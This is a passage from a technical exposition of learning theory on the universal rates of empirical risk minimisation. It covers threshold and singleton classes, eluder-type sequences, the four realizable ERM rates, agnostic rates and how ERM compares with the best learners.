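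As with thresholds, only "always 0" is a slow target. If P draws some number i with label 1 and probability p > 0, the singleton at i is the only rule that fits once i has appeared, so every ERM learner has an expected error of at most (1 − p)^n. Unlike with thresholds, a stricter definition of realizability would not rule out the slow case, because the target could be the singleton at a number that P never draws. That target belongs to H, but every example still has label 0.

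### Waiting for a 1

Both classes have simple, previously described learners that achieve an exponential rate. Each learner outputs "always 0" until the sample contains a number labelled 1. After that, the learner for singletons outputs the singleton at that number, and the learner for thresholds outputs the threshold at the smallest number labelled 1.

For singletons, let p be the probability of the number that P can draw with label 1. The expected error is then p(1 − p)^n. For thresholds, let p be the probability of the smallest number that P can draw with label 1. The expected error is then at most (1 − p)^n. Under the distributions that make ERM slow, all labels are 0 and both learners have zero error at every sample size.

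The rule "always 0" is in neither class, because every threshold rule gives label 1 to infinitely many numbers and every singleton gives it to exactly one. So both learners are improper, but only on samples without a label 1. On all other samples they output a member of H that fits the sample, as ERM does.

Suppose the examples arrive one at a time as 1, 2, 3 and so on, all with label 0. For either class, the ERM program predicts label 1 for the next number, because the smallest threshold that fits and the smallest missing number are both the next number, so it makes a mistake at every step. This is an eluder sequence, since at each step some rule fits the earlier labels and gets the next one wrong. The learner that predicts 0 until it sees a label of 1 makes no mistakes on this sequence, and for singletons it makes at most one on any sequence that some rule in H labels correctly.

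Bousquet and colleagues extend the threshold learner to half-spaces with positive weights on points with whole-number coordinates. Their learner predicts 0 everywhere until it sees a 1. After that, it predicts 1 only on the smallest convex region that contains every point labelled 1 so far and that, if it contains a point, also contains every point at least as large in all coordinates. The true half-space contains this region, so the learner never wrongly predicts 1. Every mistake is therefore at a point labelled 1 that, compared with each earlier point labelled 1, is smaller in at least one coordinate. If there were infinitely many mistakes, Ramsey's theorem would give infinitely many of these points whose values in one coordinate keep decreasing, which is impossible for whole numbers. The learner thus makes finitely many mistakes, and the earlier method of batches and votes turns it into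 one with an exponential rate.

All of these learners rely on every label being correct. Flipping a single 0 to a 1 can make the singleton learner output the wrong rule. A better design would not fully solve this. Hanneke and Moran prove that, without realizability, no learner has an exponential rate on any infinite class.

### Can ERM break ties better?

So far, ERM has broken ties in the worst way. Breaking them at random, which worked on the block class, also restores the exponential rate on the singletons. When all n labels are 0, the learner picks at random a number between 1 and 2^n + n that is missing from the sample, and outputs the singleton at that number. If P never gives the label 1, the average error is at most 2^(−n). This works because the domain is infinite. In the earlier example with 1,001 points, the learner could not find a harmless singleton among the missing points so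 easily.

On the thresholds, no such choice exists. Fix any learner that always outputs a threshold rule, and build a distribution against it from a list of numbers a₁ < a₂ < a₃ and so on, where P draws a_k with probability 2^(−k) and label 0:

1. Start with a₁ = 1.
2. Once a₁ to a_k are fixed, consider all samples of 2^k examples that contain only these numbers. There are finitely many, so the learner's outputs on them have a largest threshold.
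3. Choose a_(k+1) to be larger than a_k and at least as large as that threshold.

Suppose we draw n = 2^k examples from P. With probability at least 1/4, they all come from the first k numbers on the list. The learner's threshold is then at most a_(k+1), so the learner mislabels a_(k+1) and everything after it, which together have probability 2^(−k). Its expected error is therefore at least 1/(4n) for n = 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the learner makes random choices, we choose a_(k+1) so that the threshold exceeds it with probability at most 1/2, and the bound becomes 1/(8n).

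So even the best ERM learner has a rate of 1/n on thresholds over the whole numbers. A threshold errs on every number above it, and the learner cannot determine how far P extends. A singleton at a large number, by contrast, errs only at that number, and a random choice is unlikely to hit one that P often draws.

Adding "always 0" to H would make the fast learners proper, and they would then be ERM learners. The worst-case rates would not change, because the bad rules that already fit the sample would still fit it as well as "always 0" does.

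### Thresholds on the real line

If the thresholds range over the real line instead of the whole numbers, the star number is still 2, so the worst-case rate of ERM is still 1/n. But the class now has an infinite Littlestone tree, so the optimal rate becomes 1/n too. Every ERM learner is therefore universally optimal on this class, up to a constant that depends on P.

Tie-breaking still affects the constant. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1 and the true threshold is 1/2. The distances from 1/2 to the nearest sample points on the left and right each average about 1/n. Worst-case ERM errs by the larger distance, which averages about 1.5/n. ERM with the midpoint errs by half the difference between them, which averages about 0.5/n. By the lower bound of Antos and Lugosi, no learner can improve on the constant 0.5 for every threshold, so midpoint ERM has the best possible rate and constant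 here.

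## 2024: the four possible rates of ERM and what decides between them

In the realizable case, worst-case ERM has had four different rates on the classes so far: exponential on finite classes, 1/n on thresholds, log(n)/n on singletons and arbitrarily slow on the block class. Hanneke and Xu proved in 2024 that these are the only possible rates. For every class H with at least three rules, under the usual measurability condition, worst-case ERM has the following exact universal rate.

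| Class H | Rate of worst-case ERM |
|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, without an infinite star-eluder sequence | 1/n |
| Finite VC dimension, with an infinite star-eluder sequence | log(n)/n |
| Infinite VC dimension | Arbitrarily slow, or no convergence at all |

The number of rules determines whether the rate is exponential, and the VC dimension determines whether any rate is guaranteed. Only distinguishing 1/n from log(n)/n requires a new concept, the star-eluder sequence.

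### Three kinds of sequence

The theorem uses three kinds of infinite sequence of labelled points. In all of them, for every n, some rule in H fits the first n labels. They differ in how freely those rules can still label the next points.

In an eluder sequence, at each step some rule fits all the earlier labels but gets the next one wrong. For thresholds, the points 1, 2, 3 and so on, all with label 0, form such a sequence.

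A star-eluder sequence consists of consecutive blocks of 1, 2, 3, … labelled points. For every point in a block, some rule fits all earlier blocks and gets only that point wrong within the block. Each block is therefore a star set for the rules that fit the earlier blocks, centred at the sequence's labelling. For singletons, the blocks {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, …, all with label 0, form such a sequence because the singleton at any point is wrong only at that point. Thresholds have no such sequence because their star sets have at most two points.

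A VC-eluder sequence has blocks of the same sizes, but now the rules that fit all earlier blocks shatter the next one. The class in which each rule gives the label 1 to a subset of one block and 0 to every other point has such a sequence. If we list the blocks in order of size and label every point 0, the rules for block k fit all earlier blocks and shatter block k.

A shattered set allows any single deviation, so every VC-eluder sequence is also a star-eluder sequence, and every star-eluder sequence is an eluder sequence.

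Each infinite path down a Littlestone tree is an eluder sequence, and each infinite path down a VCL tree is a VC-eluder sequence. The trees determine the optimal rates, and they must continue after every possible label, while a sequence continues after only one. Slowing down every learner requires a whole tree, because a learner might predict either label. A single path is enough to slow down worst-case ERM, because ERM can pick a rule that fits the labels seen so far but disagrees with a later label on the path. ERM can therefore learn slowly on classes where a better learner learns fast.

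Hanneke and Xu also prove the theorem for individual targets, where the target is the labelling that P follows. ERM learns a target exponentially fast if H has no infinite eluder sequence with the target's labels, and analogous conditions determine the other rates. For thresholds on the whole numbers, "always 0" is the only target with an infinite eluder sequence, so ERM learns every other target exponentially fast, as calculated earlier.

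### Finding the sequences in a class

Every infinite class has an infinite eluder sequence. To build one, we choose a point on which two rules in H disagree. This splits H into the rules that label the point 0 and those that label it 1, and at least one part is infinite. We give the point the label of an infinite part, keep only that part and repeat. At each step, the rules we discard fit all earlier labels and get the new one wrong. A finite class of N rules has no eluder sequence longer than N − 1, because each point eliminates at least one rule.

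The same method works with blocks if H has infinite VC dimension, but it requires that a union of finitely many VC classes be a VC class. This holds because, by the Sauer-Shelah lemma, N classes of dimension at most d together produce at most N·(en/d)^d patterns on n points, which is less than 2^n for large n.

Suppose we have chosen k − 1 blocks and the rules that fit them have infinite VC dimension. These rules shatter some set of k points, which becomes the next block. Its 2^k possible labellings split the rules into 2^k parts. A finite union of classes with finite VC dimension also has finite VC dimension, so at least one part has infinite VC dimension. We give the block the labels of that part, and repeating this step produces an infinite VC-eluder sequence. Conversely, a class with such a sequence shatters sets of every size, so its VC dimension is infinite.

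### An infinite star number is not enough

The same argument does not show that an infinite star number yields an infinite star-eluder sequence. A star set has a particular centre, and the labels that remain consistent with many rules may differ from the centre's.

Hanneke and Xu give an example whose domain is split into blocks of 1, 2, 3, … points. For each point x, H contains the rule that gives label 1 to x and to all points in earlier blocks, and label 0 to everything else. Each block is a star set around the labelling "all 0", because within its block the rule for x differs from "all 0" only at x. The blocks grow without limit, so the star number is infinite. The VC dimension is 2, so the uniform rate of ERM is log(n)/n.

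But a single label 0 in block k excludes every rule for a later block, and at most k(k+1)/2 rules remain. An infinite eluder sequence can therefore contain only the label 1. No star set around the labelling "all 1" has more than two points. To see this, let x be a point in the earliest block that the star set touches. Any rule that gives x the label 0 belongs to this block or an earlier one, so it gives label 1 to at most one other point of the set. The class thus has no infinite star-eluder sequence, and its universal ERM rate is 1/n.

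If the rule for x instead gives label 1 to x and all *later* blocks, the rate changes to log(n)/n. Labels of 0 on the first k − 1 blocks are then consistent with all the rules for later points, and block k is a star set around "all 0". The blocks in their natural order therefore form a star-eluder sequence. Both classes have VC dimension 2 and an infinite star number, so these two quantities do not determine the rate. Hanneke and Xu leave open whether some other simple quantity does.

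### Every infinite class contains thresholds or singletons

Every infinite class contains rules that behave like either thresholds or singletons on some infinite set of points.

The proof starts from an infinite eluder sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, … For each j, let h_j be a rule that fits the first j − 1 labels and errs at x_j. The proof colours each pair j < i red if h_j is correct at x_i and blue if it errs there. Ramsey's theorem then gives an infinite set of indices whose pairs all have the same colour. Among the points with these indices, if the pairs are red, each h_j errs only at x_j, as a singleton does when the target is "always 0". If they are blue, each h_j errs at x_j and at every later point, as a threshold does.

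The red case gives an infinite star set, and hence a star-eluder sequence. So if ERM has a rate of 1/n on an infinite class, the class must contain a copy of the thresholds, and therefore has Littlestone trees of every finite depth. In a 2024 paper, Hanneke proved a finite counterpart: a class with star number s and Littlestone dimension L has at most 2^(sL) rules.

### Upper bounds: waiting for a simpler version space

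Earlier arguments give two of the upper bounds. For finite classes, the union bound gives an exponential rate, and for VC classes, the bound of Blumer and colleagues gives log(n)/n. The 1/n rate needs a new argument because, as the last example showed, the star number s can be infinite, which makes the bound s/(n + 1) vacuous.

If H has no infinite star-eluder sequence, then for a fixed P the data eventually reduce H to a version space on which this bound is useful. To see why, suppose that in an endless stream of examples from P, for every k, the next k examples always had a positive probability of forming a star set for the current version space, with the true labels as centre. The stream would then eventually contain a star set of one point, later a star set of two points for the rules that fit everything before it, and so on. These blocks would form an infinite star-eluder sequence. Since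 H has no such sequence, with probability one there is some k for which the probability that k fresh examples form a star set eventually becomes zero.

There is therefore a number k, depending on P, such that after k examples, with probability at least 1/2, no k fresh examples can form a star set for the version space.

We now cut the first half of a sample of n examples into batches of k. Each batch on its own simplifies the version space in this way with probability at least 1/2. One success is enough, because further examples only remove rules. The batches are independent, so they all fail with probability at most 2^(−m), where m is n/(2k) rounded down. After a success, the earlier argument of holding out one example at a time applies to the second half. Fewer than k points can be contested, which makes the expected error less than 2k/n. Altogether, every ERM learner has an expected error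 of at most

2k/n + 2^(−m).

ERM runs once on all the data. The batches appear only in the proof, whereas Bousquet and colleagues built them into their algorithm.

No single k works for every P. Take the class where each rule labels one point 1, along with every point in earlier blocks, and let P be uniform on a block of M points, all labelled 0. The star sets that remain after k examples consist of unseen points, and there are about M·e^(−k/M) of these. This number falls below k when k is about 0.57·M, so the constant grows with M.

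The same argument gives the rates for single targets. If no infinite eluder sequence has the target's labels, there is a k such that, with probability at least 1/2, every rule remaining after k examples agrees with the target except on a set of probability zero. The expected error is at most 2^(−m), where m is now n/k rounded down. If no infinite VC-eluder sequence has the target's labels, P eventually stops producing shattered sets of k points. The Sauer-Shelah lemma then bounds the number of patterns on the sampled points, and the error is of order (k/n)·log(n/k) plus an exponentially small term. This holds even if the VC dimension of H is infinite.

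The proof has to count only the sets of points that P can draw. Hanneke and Xu's proof instead refers to the star number and VC dimension of the version space on the whole domain, and these may never fall. For example, if H allows every labelling of ten points that P never draws, the version space still shatters those points after any number of examples. Their theorem still holds, because the argument above avoids this problem. Brukhim and colleagues prove similar results, which they call distributional exhaustion lemmas, for more than two labels.

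With infinitely many possible labels, exponential rates are no longer limited to finite classes. One example is the class of real polynomials of degree at most D, where the label of x is the exact value of the polynomial at x. The values at any D + 1 different points determine the polynomial, so every ERM learner has an exponential rate on this infinite class.

### Lower bounds: difficulties at every scale

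To prove the lower bounds, we let P be a distribution over the points of an infinite sequence, each with its label from the sequence. P is realizable because, for every n, some rule fits the first n points, and the probability of the remaining points tends to zero as n grows.

We give the i-th point of an eluder sequence probability 2^(−i) and argue as for thresholds on the whole numbers. ERM can output a rule that fits every point up to the last one sampled and errs on the next one. Unlike a threshold, this rule may be right on all later points, so the lower bound is half as large, 1/(16n) for every n ≥ 2. Every infinite class has an eluder sequence, so worst-case ERM cannot be faster than 1/n on any infinite class.

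For a star-eluder sequence, the proof combines infinitely many coupon-collector problems, as it did for singletons. Examples from later blocks did not affect the argument for singletons, but in general a rule that errs at one point of a block may also err on later blocks, so the sample must not contain any points from those later blocks.

The proof that Hanneke and Xu print gives the t-th block the probability 2^(−t). All later blocks together then have the same probability, and at the relevant sample size the sample almost certainly contains some of their points. Probabilities that shrink faster solve the problem. For t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, we proceed as follows:

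1. Choose the probability p_t of the t-th block.
2. Take a block of k_t points from the sequence, with k_t at least 1/p_t, and spread p_t evenly over them.
3. Set n_t = k_t·ln(k_t)/(2p_t).
4. Choose the probabilities of all later blocks so that they add up to at most 1/n_t.

Any remaining probability goes to the first point of the sequence. After n_t examples, each point of the t-th block is missing with probability about e^(−n_t·p_t/k_t), which is 1/√k_t. About √k_t of the k_t points are then missing on average, and by Chebyshev's inequality at least one is missing with probability close to 1. With probability at least 1/4, the sample also contains nothing from later blocks. ERM can then output a rule that fits the sample and errs at a missing point, so its error is at least

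p_t/k_t = ln(k_t)/(2n_t).

Since k_t is at least 1/p_t, n_t is less than k_t³, so ln(k_t) is more than a third of ln(n_t). The expected error under one fixed distribution is therefore at least ln(n_t)/(24n_t) for all large t.

For example, p₁ = 1/2 and k₁ = 100 give n₁ ≈ 460. The second block can then have p₂ = 1/1,000 and k₂ = 1,000, which gives n₂ ≈ 3.45 million. Each point in this block has probability one in a million, and about 32 of the 1,000 are missing from a sample of size n₂.

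For a VC-eluder sequence, ERM can err on all the missing points of a block at once. Let R(n) be any function that tends to zero. We choose p_t, then n_t so large that R(n_t) is at most p_t/16, and then a block with at least 8·n_t·p_t points. The later blocks again have a total probability of at most 1/n_t. With probability at least 1/4, the sample contains nothing from them. Given this, the expected number of examples from the t-th block is at most a quarter of its size, so by Markov's inequality at least half of its points are missing with probability at least 1/2. The rules that fit the earlier blocks shatter this one, so one of them fits the sample and errs on every missing point. The expected error is at least

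(1/4)·(1/2)·(p_t/2) = p_t/16 ≥ R(n_t).

ERM is therefore arbitrarily slow on every class of infinite VC dimension. But the sample sizes at which this construction makes it slow can be extremely far apart. For example, if R(n) = 1/log₂n and p₁ = 1/2, then n₁ is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, and the first block has 17 billion points. The second block can have probability at most 2^(−32). If its probability is half that, n₂ is 2^(2^37), a number with about 41 billion digits. Between n₁ and n₂, the learning curve falls far below R. After a trillion examples, the sample has almost certainly covered the first block, and the error is below 2^(−32), while R is still about 1/40.

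### How far ERM falls behind the best learner

The optimal rate of a class depends on its trees, while its ERM rate depends on its sequences. ERM is never faster than the best learner, and every class with an infinite VCL tree has infinite VC dimension. These two facts rule out four of the twelve combinations of optimal rate and ERM rate, and the other eight all occur.

| Optimal rate | ERM exponential | ERM 1/n | ERM log(n)/n | ERM arbitrarily slow |
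|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Finite classes | Thresholds on the whole numbers | Singletons on the whole numbers | Subsets of a single block |
| 1/n | Impossible | Thresholds on the real line | Half-planes | Real thresholds and the block class side by side |
| Arbitrarily slow | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | All subsets of the whole numbers |

In five of these eight cases, worst-case ERM is slower than the best learner. On a VC class, the gap is largest when the best learner has an exponential rate and worst-case ERM has a rate of log(n)/n.

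ERM can also be slower than the optimal rate on a class that people use, such as half-planes. A line can separate any one of finitely many points on a circle from the rest, so any infinite sequence of distinct points on the circle, all labelled 0, is a star-eluder sequence. Hanneke and Xu conclude that ERM's exact rate on half-planes is log(n)/n, whereas the optimal rate is 1/n.

### Constants that do not depend on the distribution

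A rate of C/n is not very informative if C can be anything. Hanneke and Xu therefore also bound the learning curve by a main term that is the same for all P, plus an exponentially small term that depends on P. The main term uses the VC-eluder dimension, which is the largest d for which H has an infinite sequence of blocks of d points, each shattered by the rules that fit the earlier blocks. If d is finite, the expected error of every ERM learner is at most

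28·d·log₂(n)/n + 2^(−m),

where m is n/(2κ) rounded down and κ depends on P. For some P, worst-case ERM has an expected error of at least d/(18n) at infinitely many n.

The VC-eluder dimension is at most the VC dimension and can be much smaller. The earlier class, whose rules label ten special points arbitrarily and act as a singleton on the whole numbers, has VC dimension 11 but VC-eluder dimension only 1, because the special points no longer matter once the sample contains them. If each special point has probability 1/100, a sample of about 270 examples contains all ten with probability 1/2. For 10,000 examples, the bound of Blumer and colleagues for VC dimension 11 is 0.027. Using the first half of the sample to find the special points and applying the same bound to the second half, with dimension 1, gives 0.0069, plus a failure probability of about 0.000004.

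Replacing shattered sets with star sets in the same definition gives the star-eluder dimension s. If s is finite, the main term becomes 160·(d/n)·log₂(s/d), which has no log(n) factor. In this case, for some P, the error is also at least log₂(s)/(12n) for infinitely many n. Some classes have blocks of every fixed size s but no single sequence in which the blocks keep growing. On these classes, ERM has a rate of 1/n for every P, but the constant can be arbitrarily large.

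### Does the worst ERM learner matter?

Nobody runs worst-case ERM, so one can object that we learn little about actual programs from its rate. On half-planes, for instance, the support vector machine is an ERM learner with an expected error of at most 3/(n + 1), without the logarithm in the worst-case ERM rate.

The main reply is that the classical theory makes the same comparison, since the 1971 theorem gives a guarantee for every ERM learner on a VC class, however it breaks ties. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) defines the output of ERM only as some rule with the fewest training errors, and it bases the standard justification of ERM on that definition. To see how this guarantee changes when P is fixed, we have to consider the same family of learners. The 2024 theorem shows that being an ERM learner guarantees an exponential rate only on finite classes.

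Some slow learners are also quite ordinary programs that try thresholds or singletons in order and return the first that fits, using no information about P. Breaking ties at random does not always help. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies a setting in which each training example is a list of labelled points. It proves that a learner that picks uniformly at random among the rules that fit can be worse than the best learner by a logarithmic factor.

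These replies justify the theorem as a statement about the ERM principle, but the objection still holds against using its lower bounds to predict how a particular program will perform.

The sequences also matter for other learners. Hanneke, Moran and Thiessen (2025), in *Marginal-Nonuniform PAC Learnability*, study guarantees whose constants may depend on how P distributes the points but not on the target. According to Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning*, the best possible rate with such guarantees is exponential, linear or arbitrarily slow. The linear rate is of order d/n, where d is the VC-eluder dimension. The exponential rate occurs only for finite classes, and the arbitrarily slow rate only for classes of infinite VC dimension.

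An eluder sequence shows why an infinite class cannot have an exponential rate here. Suppose the i-th point has probability 2^(−i) and the sample stops just before x_t. The target may be the sequence's own labelling, or a rule that agrees with it before x_t but differs at x_t. Both give the sample the same labels, so every learner errs at x_t for one of them. For thresholds on the whole numbers, the learner that predicts 0 until it sees a 1 has an exponential rate for each target, but the constants get worse as the target threshold increases. If one set of constants must cover all targets, ERM is again within a logarithmic factor of the best learner on every VC class.

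Hanneke and Xu left open which rates are possible for the best ERM learner, and the answer still seems to be unknown in late 2026. Thresholds and singletons on the whole numbers show that neither the trees nor the sequences determine the best ERM learner's rate. Both classes have an exponential optimal rate, and worst-case ERM is slower on the singletons than on the thresholds, but the best ERM learner is slower on the thresholds.

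## 2025 and 2026: the same question when no rule in the class is perfect

The 2024 theorem, which gives four rates, assumes that H contains perfect or almost perfect rules. In 2025, Hanneke and Xu dropped this assumption and asked how fast the excess risk of worst-case ERM falls when P is fixed but otherwise arbitrary. For classes with at least three rules, only three rates are possible.

| Class H | ERM, realizable case | ERM, agnostic case |
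|---|---|---|
| Finite | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite, with finite VC dimension | 1/n or log(n)/n | o(1/√n) |
| Infinite VC dimension | Arbitrarily slow, or no convergence | Arbitrarily slow, or no convergence |

The first and last rows have short proofs. In a class of N rules, let g be the smallest positive excess risk of any rule. If every empirical error is within g/2 of the true error, ERM's excess risk is below g and therefore zero. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, this condition fails with probability at most 2N·e^(−ng²/2). With 1,024 rules, g = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the 2,125 examples that earlier guaranteed an excess risk of at most 0.1 now guarantee zero excess risk. For infinite VC dimension, the realizable lower bound still applies because the agnostic case includes all realizable distributions.

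### Faster than 1/√n, but by no fixed margin

A function is o(1/√n) if it becomes negligible compared with 1/√n as n grows. Calling o(1/√n) an exact rate means two things. Under every P, the excess risk of every ERM learner is o(1/√n). But for every function T(n) that is o(1/√n), there is a P under which some ERM learner has an excess risk of at least T(n) for infinitely many n. ERM's excess risk therefore always shrinks faster than 1/√n, but no specific faster rate is guaranteed under every P.

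Thresholds on the whole numbers show how this happens. Let P draw x with probability 2^(−x) and give it the label 0 with probability (1 + 2^(−ax))/2, where a ≥ 0 is fixed. For a = 0 there is no noise, and this is the earlier example with rate 1/n. For a > 0 the labels of large numbers are almost fair coin flips. Label 0 is still more likely for every x, so the thresholds approach the lowest error as t grows.

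The threshold t has an excess risk of order 2^(−(1+a)t). In a sample of n examples, it therefore makes about n·2^(−(1+a)t) more mistakes than "always 0" on average, while chance moves this difference by about √(n·2^(−t)). Chance dominates once 2^((1+2a)t) exceeds n. ERM typically ends up near the threshold where the two are equal, and its excess risk is of order

n^(−(1+a)/(1+2a)).

| a | Order of ERM's excess risk | Value at n = 1,000,000, without constants |
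|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/n | 0.000001 |
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | 0.0001 |
| 2 | n^(−3/5) | 0.00025 |
| 10 | n^(−11/21) | 0.00072 |
| For comparison | 1/√n | 0.001 |

Every exponent is above 1/2, but a large a brings it as close to 1/2 as one likes.

### Localisation

The uniform bound of order √(d/n) covers the largest gap between empirical and true error anywhere in H. But as in chaining, if two rules disagree with probability r, the difference between their empirical errors fluctuates by only about √(r/n). Localisation uses this smaller fluctuation for rules close to the best one.

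Hanneke and Xu prove a bound that covers all pairs of rules in a VC class at once. With high probability, the difference between two empirical errors is within order

√(r·d·log(1/r)/n) + d·log(1/r)/n

of the difference between the true errors, for every pair with r between d/n and 1/2. This improves on a 1974 result of Vapnik and Chervonenkis by a logarithmic factor.

The uniform bound limits the excess risk of ERM's output to order √(d/n), so the output is one of the nearly best rules when n is large. If nearly best rules disagree only rarely with some even better rule, r is small, and the bound above becomes o(1/√n).

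It remains to show that r tends to zero. If it did not, then for some c > 0 we could find a rule with small excess risk that disagrees with every much better rule with probability at least c. Among those better rules we could find another with the same property, and so on without end. Any two rules in this list would disagree with probability at least c. But the count used earlier for chaining shows that a VC class cannot contain infinitely many rules that are all this far apart.

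The comparison has to be with a nearby better rule, since H may have several best rules that are far apart. For example, if all labels are fair coin flips, "always 0" and "always 1" disagree everywhere, but both have an error rate of 1/2.

In the threshold example, a rule with excess risk ε disagrees with "always 0" with probability of order ε^(1/(1+a)). Substituting this for r in ε = √(r/n) and solving for ε gives the rates in the table. The speed at which r shrinks depends on P and can be arbitrarily slow, so the theorem gives no fixed margin.

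### Noise on an eluder sequence

Every infinite class has an infinite eluder sequence, and the right noise on its points slows ERM to almost 1/√n. The following construction is a variant of the one that Hanneke and Xu use. For the points x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, we proceed in order:

1. Choose the probability p_i of x_i.
2. Choose a sample size n_i, which may be as large as we like.
3. Give x_i its label from the sequence with probability 1/2 + 0.375/√(n_i·p_i), and the opposite label otherwise.
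4. Choose the probabilities of all later points so that they add up to at most 1/(100n_i).

Any remaining probability goes to x₁. After n_i examples, the sample contains no later point with probability at least 0.99. If n_i is large enough, the majority label is almost certainly right at every earlier point. At x_i, the majority is wrong with probability about 0.23. In that case, the rule that fits the sequence before x_i and errs at x_i has the fewest training errors. The mistake at x_i costs 0.75·√(p_i/n_i), so the expected excess risk is at least about

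0.17·√(p_i/n_i).

Because we choose n_i after p_i, we can make n_i large enough that this exceeds T(n_i) for any given T(n) = o(1/√n). For example, let T(n) = 1/(√n·ln n), with p₁ close to 1 and n₁ = 1,000. The more likely label at x₁ then has probability 0.512, and ERM's expected excess risk at 1,000 examples is about 0.0053, which is above T(1,000) ≈ 0.0046. The second point has probability at most 10^(−5), and n₂ has more than 800 digits. As in the realizable case, the learning curve may fall far below T between successive n_i.

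This lower bound applies to every ERM learner. When most training labels at x_i are wrong, every rule with the fewest training errors predicts the wrong label there. In the realizable case, a suitable way of breaking ties gave ERM an exponential rate on the singletons, but tie-breaking cannot do so here.

The construction also shows why star-eluder sequences no longer separate 1/n from log(n)/n. With noise, any eluder sequence already makes ERM almost as slow as 1/√n, and localisation ensures that no VC class is slower. A star-eluder sequence can still add a logarithm under particular distributions without changing the exact rate for the class.

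### The role of the more likely label

For a given P, the Bayes-optimal rule assigns to every point its more likely label. It has the lowest error of all rules, and it need not belong to H. Hanneke and Xu show that this rule determines which distributions can be slow. Among the distributions that share a Bayes-optimal rule, ERM has

- an exponential rate if H has no infinite eluder sequence with that rule's labels,
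- the rate o(1/√n) if H has such an eluder sequence but no such VC-eluder sequence,
- arbitrarily slow rates if H has such a VC-eluder sequence.

For thresholds on the whole numbers, every label in an infinite eluder sequence is 0. ERM is therefore exponentially fast, however strong the noise, whenever the more likely label is 1 at all but finitely many numbers. If the more likely label is 0 at infinitely many numbers, some choice of probabilities makes ERM slow.

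The target plays this role in the realizable case, but the best rule in H cannot always play it when no rule is perfect. In one counterexample, the points are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Rule A in H gives label 1 only to 0, and rule B gives label 1 to everything except 0. For each i ≥ 1, H also contains a rule that gives label 1 to 0 and i only. Suppose P draws 0 half of the time, and label 1 is slightly less likely than label 0 at every number, with the same overall probability when the number is 0 as when it is not. A and B then both have a true error of exactly 1/2, which is the lowest in H. No infinite eluder sequence has B's labels, but ERM can still be slow, because it may output one of the infinitely many rules that are almost as good as A. The Bayes-optimal rule is "always 0", and an infinite eluder sequence does have its labels, namely the points 1, 2, 3 and so on with label 0.

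### The best learner is almost exponential on some infinite classes

In January 2026, Hanneke and Moran determined the optimal agnostic rates. Finite classes with at least two rules have the rate e^(−n). For infinite classes, the rate depends on the same two trees as in the realizable case:

- Without an infinite Littlestone tree, the optimal rate is e^(−o(n)), called near-exponential.
- With an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, it is o(1/√n).
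- With an infinite VCL tree, the class requires arbitrarily slow rates.

A near-exponential rate means that for every function ψ(n) that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n, some learner has the rate e^(−ψ(n)). But no learner has an exponential rate on an infinite class.

The reason is again an eluder sequence. Let P draw each x_i with probability 2^(−i) and flip the sequence's label with probability 1/10. For a given i, let h_i be a rule that fits the sequence's labels before x_i but errs at x_i. Compare P with a second distribution that is the same before x_i but always follows h_i from x_i onwards. By chance, the noise in a sample from P can make all labels from x_i onwards agree with h_i. The learner then cannot tell the two distributions apart. If it usually succeeds under the second, it usually labels x_i wrongly in these samples from P.

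About 2n/2^i examples fall on x_i or later points, and rarely more than twice as many. For large n, the excess risk under P is therefore at least of order

2^(−i)·10^(−4n/2^i).

For i = 10 this falls like 10^(−n/256), and for i = 20 like 10^(−n/262,144). All these bounds hold for the same P, so no exponential rate is slow enough to satisfy all of them.

### A margin in place of the fewest mistakes

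For thresholds on the whole numbers, a small change to ERM gives a near-exponential rate. The learner outputs ERM's threshold only if that threshold makes at least n^(3/4) fewer training errors than "always 0". Otherwise it outputs "always 0".

With 10,000 examples, the threshold has to make 1,000 fewer errors than "always 0". If no threshold has a lower true error rate than "always 0", the probability that one passes this test is at most about n·e^(−√n/2), by Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the sample points. For n = 10,000, this is about 2 × 10^(−18). If the best threshold's true error rate is lower by some a > 0, the learner finds a best threshold with exponentially high probability once n is well above 1/a⁴, which is 10,000 for a = 0.1 and 100 million for a = 0.01.

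A larger margin brings the rate closer to exponential, but the learner then needs more data before it can use a useful threshold. The rate stays slower than exponential because the margin, as a fraction of n, must tend to zero. Otherwise some useful thresholds would be excluded however large n became.

Hanneke and Moran extend the use of margins to all classes without an infinite Littlestone tree. The earlier method of batches and votes needs correct labels, so they train its learner on all 2^b possible labellings of a batch of b points. One of these labellings matches the Bayes-optimal rule, and they use fresh data to choose among the resulting rules. A batch of 20 points requires about a million training runs, so this again proves what is possible without giving a practical method.

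That method works if H can come arbitrarily close to the Bayes-optimal error. Otherwise, a different learner whose error approaches the Bayes-optimal error under every P eventually has lower error than every rule in H. A final test with a margin chooses between the two.

The table compares ERM with the best learner in the agnostic case.

| Class H | Example | Worst-case ERM | Best learner |
|---|---|---|---|
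| Finite | 1,024 rules | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Infinite VC class, no infinite Littlestone tree | Thresholds on the whole numbers | o(1/√n) | e^(−o(n)) |
| VC class with an infinite Littlestone tree | Half-planes | o(1/√n) | o(1/√n) |
| Infinite VC dimension, no infinite Littlestone tree | Non-decreasing rules on pairs of whole numbers | Arbitrarily slow | e^(−o(n)) |
| Infinite VC dimension, infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree | Real thresholds and the block class side by side | Arbitrarily slow | o(1/√n) |
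| Infinite VCL tree | All subsets of the whole numbers | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

In the fourth row, a rule that labels a pair 1 also gives label 1 to every pair at least as large in both coordinates. For any k, the rules can label the pairs (1, k), (2, k − 1), …, (k, 1) in every possible way, because none of these pairs is at least as large as another in both coordinates. The VC dimension is therefore infinite.

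On VC classes, noise widens the largest gap between ERM and the best learner. Where the gap is largest in the realizable case, ERM's rate is log(n)/n and the best learner's is exponential. With noise, ERM's rate can be almost as slow as 1/√n while the best learner's is near-exponential. On half-planes, however, ERM is slower by a logarithmic factor only in the realizable case, and its rate is optimal with noise.

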